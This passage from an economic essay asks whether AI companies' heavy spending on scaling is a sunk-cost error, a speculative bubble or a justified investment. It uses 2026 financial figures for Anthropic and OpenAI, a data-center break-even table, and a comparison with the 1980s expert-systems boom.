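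AI companies may see themselves in a similar position. *What happens when the AI bubble pops?* (Carrigan, 2026) suggests that even a 1% chance of a rival building an enormously powerful AI might seem too dangerous to ignore. *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather* (Olson, 2025) describes Meta as scrambling to match OpenAI. Governments may feel the same pressure. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025) compares countries that add computing capacity without a clear near-term purpose to the nuclear powers of the cold war. A newcomer would face the same threat, so past spending does not drive any of them.

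A small chance of a large payoff can also justify limited spending. Suppose the $20 billion project, if finished, has a 20% chance of being worth $50 billion and an 80% chance of being worth $5 billion. The average value is $14 billion, so the company should not commit to finishing. But if a $1 billion trial would reveal which outcome to expect, the company could run the trial and finish only if the result was good. On average it would gain $5 billion. The trial is worth paying for only if the company would stop after a bad result.

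Existing assets affect the decision because they lower the cost of the next step. A data center that already has buildings, cooling and a power connection needs only new chips. Carrigan adds that owners could convert data centers to other uses at some loss, so part of their cost isn't sunk. This argument gets weaker with time, because chips are a large part of the cost and Storm expects them to become economically obsolete within two or three years. A company that replaces them is making a new investment, which has to pay for itself.

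In a speculative bubble, people pay more for an asset than its likely earnings justify, often because they expect to resell it for more. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026) notes that the share prices of large technology companies increasingly reflect expected long-run income from AI as well as current earnings. Those expectations may be right, so high prices don't prove there is a bubble. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) concludes that no single test can settle the matter, since statistical tests can detect explosive prices but can't show that buyers are irrational. A crash would also help distinguish a bubble from a sunk-cost error. Spending that depended on the bubble would end once companies lost access to cheap capital, while executives trying to vindicate their earlier decisions would look for other funding.

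### Evidence that would establish the charge

Four kinds of evidence would support the charge, especially in combination:

1. A company's own forecast, at the time of the decision, gave the next investment a worse return than an available alternative.
2. The people who decided gave past spending as a reason to continue.
3. Companies with more money already invested continued more often than others with the same prospects.
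4. Spending fell after the people responsible for the original decision left, although the prospects had not changed.

Politicians sometimes supply the second kind of evidence openly. Arkes and Blumer quote a US senator who said in 1981 that ending a waterway project would be "a serious waste of funds already invested". Even this isn't conclusive. They acknowledge that the senator may have had other motives and used the argument only because it seemed likely to persuade people. Internal records from an AI company would be stronger evidence than a speech.

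Researchers have looked for the third and fourth kinds in other fields. Staw and Ha Hoang found in 1995 that professional basketball teams gave more playing time to players they had picked early in the draft, even after accounting for the players' performance. Staw and other colleagues later found that banks wrote off more bad loans after senior managers left. Nobody has published a comparable study of AI companies, and one would be difficult because there are only a few such companies and their prospects differ.

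Continued spending by the biggest spenders is not enough to show a sunk-cost error. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a cycle in which investment produced more capable systems, which attracted users and then more investment. In that cycle, past spending led to further spending because it provided evidence of what AI could earn.

Some public evidence counts against calling continued spending a sunk-cost error. xAI started in 2023 with no earlier investment in language models to defend, and still scaled up its training very quickly. OpenAI soon withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service, even though the model was expensive to train. LeCun's new company has raised more than $1 billion to pursue an alternative to language models, which suggests that investors can change direction too. These examples are only suggestive, because a company can drop one model and still cling to the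 strategy behind it, and LeCun's backers may not be the people who paid for the earlier spending.

How companies respond to disappointing revenue would be a better test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says companies may sharply reduce their spending on scaling if it fails to bring in enough money. If they did, over-optimistic forecasts would explain the earlier spending better than a sunk-cost error would. The critics would have a strong case if companies kept spending after their own forecasts no longer justified it, with no threat from rivals and no cheaper way to learn more.

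## Whether further spending on scaling is justified

AI companies keep the forecasts behind their investments private, so outsiders have to judge the spending from accounts, contracts and prices. Anthropic has published the most detail because it filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026.

### What the companies earn and spend

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company still made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts. It also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Its net loss was $23.3 billion,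 mostly because notes that convert into shares rose in value.

According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter. That spending rose by about $4.3 billion while revenue rose by about $5.4 billion, so each extra dollar of spending came with only about $1.25 of extra revenue. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because some of the new compute went into research that may pay off later. Anthropic's operations also brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the first nine months of the year.

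OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its sales nearly tripled in a year to about $10 billion a quarter, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026), but its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. The loss shrank relative to revenue, from $1.50 per dollar of revenue to $1.09, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report on the same figures. But the numbers imply that costs rose by about $4.1 billion while revenue rose by $3.3 billion, and they exclude $2.6 billion of stock compensation.

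In October, OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Some people took this as a sign that AI companies' business models were weaker than their leaders had suggested, and the lower figure added to talk of a bubble.

The large cloud companies spend much more than either developer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts their capital spending at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion in the quarter before. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) gives an expected total of nearly $700 billion for the year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

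Anthropic's future spending commitments are larger still. They total about $895 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That $70 billion is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments. The main danger, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026), is that Anthropic must pay for this capacity while its customers can leave at any time.

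### Three kinds of spending

"Scaling" can mean larger pretraining runs, more reinforcement learning and experiments, or more capacity for serving users. No company publishes a full breakdown of its spending on these, but combining several estimates gives a rough one.

OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the training runs that produce released models, including both pretraining and reinforcement learning, used 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. The table applies OpenAI's 2024 share to its 2025 compute.

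| Use of compute | Rough share | If larger pretraining runs stopped helping |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of released models | Less than 5% | Making these runs bigger would be a waste |
| Reinforcement learning, experiments and other research | At least 45% | Mostly still useful |
| Serving users | About 50% | Useful as long as customers pay enough |

Even with MiniMax's higher share, final runs would take only about 11% of the total. The first row understates how much spending depends on pretraining, because many experiments prepare for a larger pretraining run and would lose their purpose if such runs stopped helping. Still, a stall in pretraining would not affect most of the spending.

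The hundreds of billions that cloud companies spend are even less closely tied to pretraining. At the end of 2025, the five best-equipped frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Google and Meta use much of their share to select advertisements and recommend videos. Critics who cite total data-center spending as the cost of a failed theory about language models are therefore counting many chips used for other purposes.

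A company can also move chips from one use to another. xAI, now part of SpaceX, built a data center called Colossus 1 for its own models, then rented all of it to Anthropic, along with part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year. A developer that gives up on bigger training runs can use its chips to serve customers instead, if demand is high enough.

Epoch AI, relying partly on press reports of Anthropic's projections, estimates that in 2025 the company spent $2.7 billion on compute to serve users who paid it $4.5 billion. By this estimate, serving users was profitable, but the company lost money because it spent another $4.1 billion on compute for research and development, besides salaries and other costs. Stopping research would have made the loss much smaller, but customers would soon have had reason to switch to a better model. The two kinds of spending are therefore hard to judge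 separately for long, because revenue from users helps fund the research that keeps them.

### A break-even calculation

Whether a data center pays for itself depends on its cost, how much rent its chips earn and for how long, but the owner knows only the cost in advance.

Analysts usually measure AI computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of the cost per H100. The big cloud companies' capital spending has grown by about 70% a year, so nearly $700 billion in 2026 implies about $410 billion in 2025. During 2025 the computing power of the world's AI chips tripled to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, an increase of about 13 million. Dividing the 2025 spending by that increase gives about $31,000 per H100, including its share of the building and cooling. This estimate could easily be wrong by a third, because other buyers bought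 some of the chips and the cloud companies spent some of the money on other things.

A data center equal to a million H100s would then cost about $30 billion. Denain and Wu assume a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16 billion for 2025, divided by the chips it probably had, works out at roughly $2 per chip-hour. At that rent, a million chips in constant use would bring in $17.5 billion a year. The table shows the owner's total gain or loss before interest, assuming that electricity, repairs and staff cost $4.4 billion a year and that the rent never changes.

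| Rent per chip-hour | Chips earn for 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | −$13 billion | −$4 billion | +$14 billion |
| $2.00 | −$4 billion | +$9 billion | +$36 billion |
| $3.00 | +$14 billion | +$36 billion | +$79 billion |

Storm expects chips to become obsolete within two or three years, which would put the result in the $2 case between a loss of $4 billion and a gain of $9 billion. If the chips last five years, all three cases would be profitable.

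But the rent on a chip usually falls gradually as better chips appear, rather than ending on a particular day. Epoch AI finds that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If the rent starts at $2 and falls in step with that improvement, the owner's gain after five years shrinks from $36 billion to about $3.5 billion, which is less than the interest on $30 billion. Whether the owner profits therefore depends on how much people will pay for old chips.

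Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the cost of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% during the year. It also estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold, though the two are hard to compare. Anthropic's use of expensive short-term capacity is another sign of shortage. As long as the shortage lasts, old chips keep their value and most new data centers will look like good investments. If demand grew more slowly than supply for even a year or two, rents could fall quickly, since the owner of a finished data center earns more by renting it out cheaply than by leaving it idle.

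The tenants must also be able to pay their rent. PitchBook (2026), a financial-data company, estimated Anthropic's gross margin in the second quarter at about 44%. Prices could therefore fall by 44% before they no longer covered the cost of serving customers, though that would leave nothing for research. Anthropic has already lost about $600 million in quarterly revenue to price cuts and discounts, according to Nolan. However, the cost of reaching a given level of performance keeps falling fast, so Anthropic can cut prices somewhat without hurting its margin.

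This calculation does not depend directly on whether pretraining has stalled, but it does favor building in stages, because an owner who builds half now can see how rents change before paying for the rest. Anthropic, however, has committed to much more than the next stage.

### Other uses for the money

Building a data center that breaks even may still be a mistake if the money would have done more good elsewhere. Marcus wants more of the money to go to hybrid systems, and the successes of AlphaGeometry and the Tufts robot planner are good evidence for some of these systems.

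However, this kind of research doesn't need a trillion dollars. One percent of the cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 would be about $7 billion, which is more than Anthropic spent on compute for all its research and development in 2025. The companies could spend that much on hybrids and still build nearly as many data centers. Marcus is therefore wrong to present the next trillion as a choice between language models and hybrids, although he may well be right that hybrids get too little money. It is also hard to say how much they get now, since Google DeepMind, a division of one of the biggest spenders, built several of the best examples.

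Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who served on the AI100 panel, argues in *On the slow death of scaling* that gains from compute have become less dependable and that better ideas now matter more. Dubach (2026) summarizes her paper in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. Hooker collected two years of results from a public leaderboard of open models and found that small models repeatedly beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, did better than Falcon, with 180 billion, and Aya 23, also with 8 billion, did better than BLOOM, with 176 billion. Hooker also points out that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss.

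The examples show that parameter count is a poor measure of quality, but the smaller models are also newer. Llama 3 has about a twentieth of Falcon's parameters, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as Falcon's developers used, so its training took about a fifth of Falcon's compute. That is still a large saving. It shows how much methods and data had improved, and developers could apply the same improvements to a large model. Hooker's comparison would be evidence against scaling only if large models trained with the new methods were no better than small ones, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a lower loss than the smaller Opus 5.5 from the same batch.

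An older example from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, favors her position more. Projections from scaling suggested that increasing the budget from $10 million to $100 million would raise the share of AI-written programs that pass their tests from about 65% to 75%, and that even a trillion dollars would reach only 90%. People had already beaten the projected scores by finding better ways to use existing models. CSET nevertheless thought that shrinking gains might continue to justify rising costs, since a small improvement can make a model useful for something new.

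Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that diminishing returns will bring cheaper models close to the best ones. Under the 2022 scaling law, if one developer always has a hundred times as much compute as another, the gap between their models' losses in the earlier worked example falls from 0.13 to 0.06 after both scale up a hundredfold, even though the leader still spends a hundred times as much.

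Followers have other advantages. Denain and Wu note that a company can skip many of the experiments by learning from the leaders which ideas work. It can also train on a leader's outputs. Anthropic says MiniMax did this with more than 13 million exchanges with Claude.

The best economic argument against spending heavily at the frontier is that the lead is short, which can be true even while models improve rapidly. A small difference in loss may still correspond to a large difference in what models can do, and customers have so far paid well for the best models. But in October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model scored about as well on a combined measure of cybersecurity skills as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. If other abilities follow the same pattern, a developer has to recover its research costs in little more than half a year, or from customers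 who value staying with the same supplier.

The companies usually reply that new methods also need compute, since researchers have to find them and test whether they work at scale. OpenAI's spending supports this, since about nine-tenths of its research and development compute in 2024 went to work outside the final training runs. Some good ideas also appear to fail when researchers try them only on small models, as reinforcement learning did at first at DeepSeek.

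The reply justifies a large research budget, but not an unlimited one. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent between $140 million and $220 million on research compute in about a year and produced respectable models, though they could copy what OpenAI and others had paid to discover. Compute also isn't always the bottleneck in finding ideas. A company that doubles its chips without hiring more good researchers may mostly use them for experiments it had previously considered not worth running.

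### The expert-systems boom and bust

An earlier boom in AI investment, which went into symbolic AI, ended badly. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), a paper for the main American AI conference, compares it with the present boom. XCON, the program that configured Digital's computers, was one of the successes that attracted money to expert systems in the 1980s. By 1985, companies were investing about $1 billion a year. New firms such as Teknowledge and Intellicorp sold "shells", inference engines without rules. Others, such as Symbolics, sold computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language used for most AI software.

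Both businesses failed. Customers wanted systems that already contained knowledge of their field, and writing down that knowledge was the expensive part. General-purpose workstations from Sun and others soon did the same work as Lisp machines at a far lower price. The expert systems were unreliable outside the cases their developers had foreseen, could not learn, and were expensive to maintain. They also tended to handle only a small part of a professional's job. For example, a program that diagnosed diseases was little help to doctors, who spend little of their time on diagnosis.

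The current AI boom resembles an earlier one in some ways. Language models still make odd mistakes that are hard to foresee, and Senator cites a finding from an MIT project that 95% of companies' pilot projects with generative AI were failing. A program that writes code very well may save a business less than expected if most of the work isn't coding. Data centers could also lose their value long before they wear out, as Lisp machines did when cheaper hardware arrived.

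The differences between expert systems and language models matter more for the argument about scaling, though. Developers of expert systems couldn't solve their main problem by spending more, because people had to write and repair every rule. A language model gets its knowledge from training, so more compute and data improve it, even if the returns diminish. Customers also pay far more for language models. Anthropic's revenue in one quarter was 17 times the whole industry's estimated investment in 1985, before adjusting for inflation, and had grown twelvefold in a year. Senator also points out that some of the richest companies in the world now supply AI hardware as part of their ordinary computing infrastructure, whereas small firms sold Lisp machines mainly to research laboratories.

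Senator distinguishes three ways a boom can end: *disillusionment*, when funding dries up; *realism*, when enthusiasm subsides gradually and people learn what the technology is good for; and *explosion*, when the technology transforms the world as promised. He puts expert systems in the first category and the internet in the last. The internet example should worry investors more than it reassures them, because many people who invested in the late 1990s lost their money even though the internet did change the world.

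The history of symbolic AI is also a problem for Marcus. Funding for hand-written rules collapsed, but the rules survived inside ordinary software, for example as a feature of Oracle's databases. That supports using symbolic components, as AI companies already do, but gives little reason to expect a large investment in symbolic AI to do better now than it did in the 1980s.

### Which descriptions fit the spending

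Anthropic's spending on capacity to serve customers looks justified, at least for now. Customers use all the capacity the company can rent, and they pay more for it than it costs. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, so it has relied less on investors' money than its headline losses suggest. OpenAI's spending is harder to defend on current results, because its costs are still growing by more than its revenue. That spending might be justified if its margins keep improving as they did in the third quarter, but the October revision of its revenue is a reason for caution.

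The long-term commitments may turn out well, but they are premature because companies are making them years before anyone can know the demand. PitchBook calculates that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to seven times its present rate, to justify a value of $965 billion. Growth of 50% to 60% a year would be enough, and Anthropic grew by 47% in the third quarter alone. But it had grown by 144% in the quarter before, so its recent growth is a poor guide to its revenue even six months ahead.

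Compute can't keep growing at its present rate for long. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, they could keep quadrupling their compute each year only if capital spending more than doubled annually. Starting from about $1 trillion in 2027, spending could grow that fast only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop when compute grows more slowly, because chips will still improve and companies can train new models with the compute they have. But a developer takes a large risk by signing contracts on the assumption that its business will keep growing as it did in 2026.

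There is also direct evidence of a race. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, and it wants most measures for slowing the frontier to apply to the whole industry. It did postpone its next pretraining run by six weeks, which shows that it will make a small concession on its own. A company that believes it must keep up or fail cares less than an ordinary investor about the break-even point of a single data center, which makes overbuilding by the industry more likely.

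"Bubble" may describe OpenAI's spending better than the cloud companies'. Epoch AI notes that building takes most of the cloud companies' operating profits, but they can continue without money from the stock market as long as those profits last. OpenAI has to raise money to cover its losses. If capital becomes scarce, its plans will be the first test of how much of the building depended on investors' enthusiasm.

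A sunk-cost error is the worst fit of the five. The companies spent or promised most of the money in the last two years, in response to revenue that had grown severalfold. They have also cut back where results disappointed them, which people who cannot let go of a past investment don't do. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an expensive model that impressed few people, and only later went back to larger pretraining runs. SpaceX rented its data center to a competitor instead of keeping it for its own models.

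Once Anthropic has committed to pay for computing capacity, it owes most of the cost whatever it does next, so using the chips for a doubtful experiment may be sensible. Outsiders could mistake this for a sunk-cost error. Anthropic would make that error if it signed new contracts to justify the old ones after its own forecasts had turned against them.
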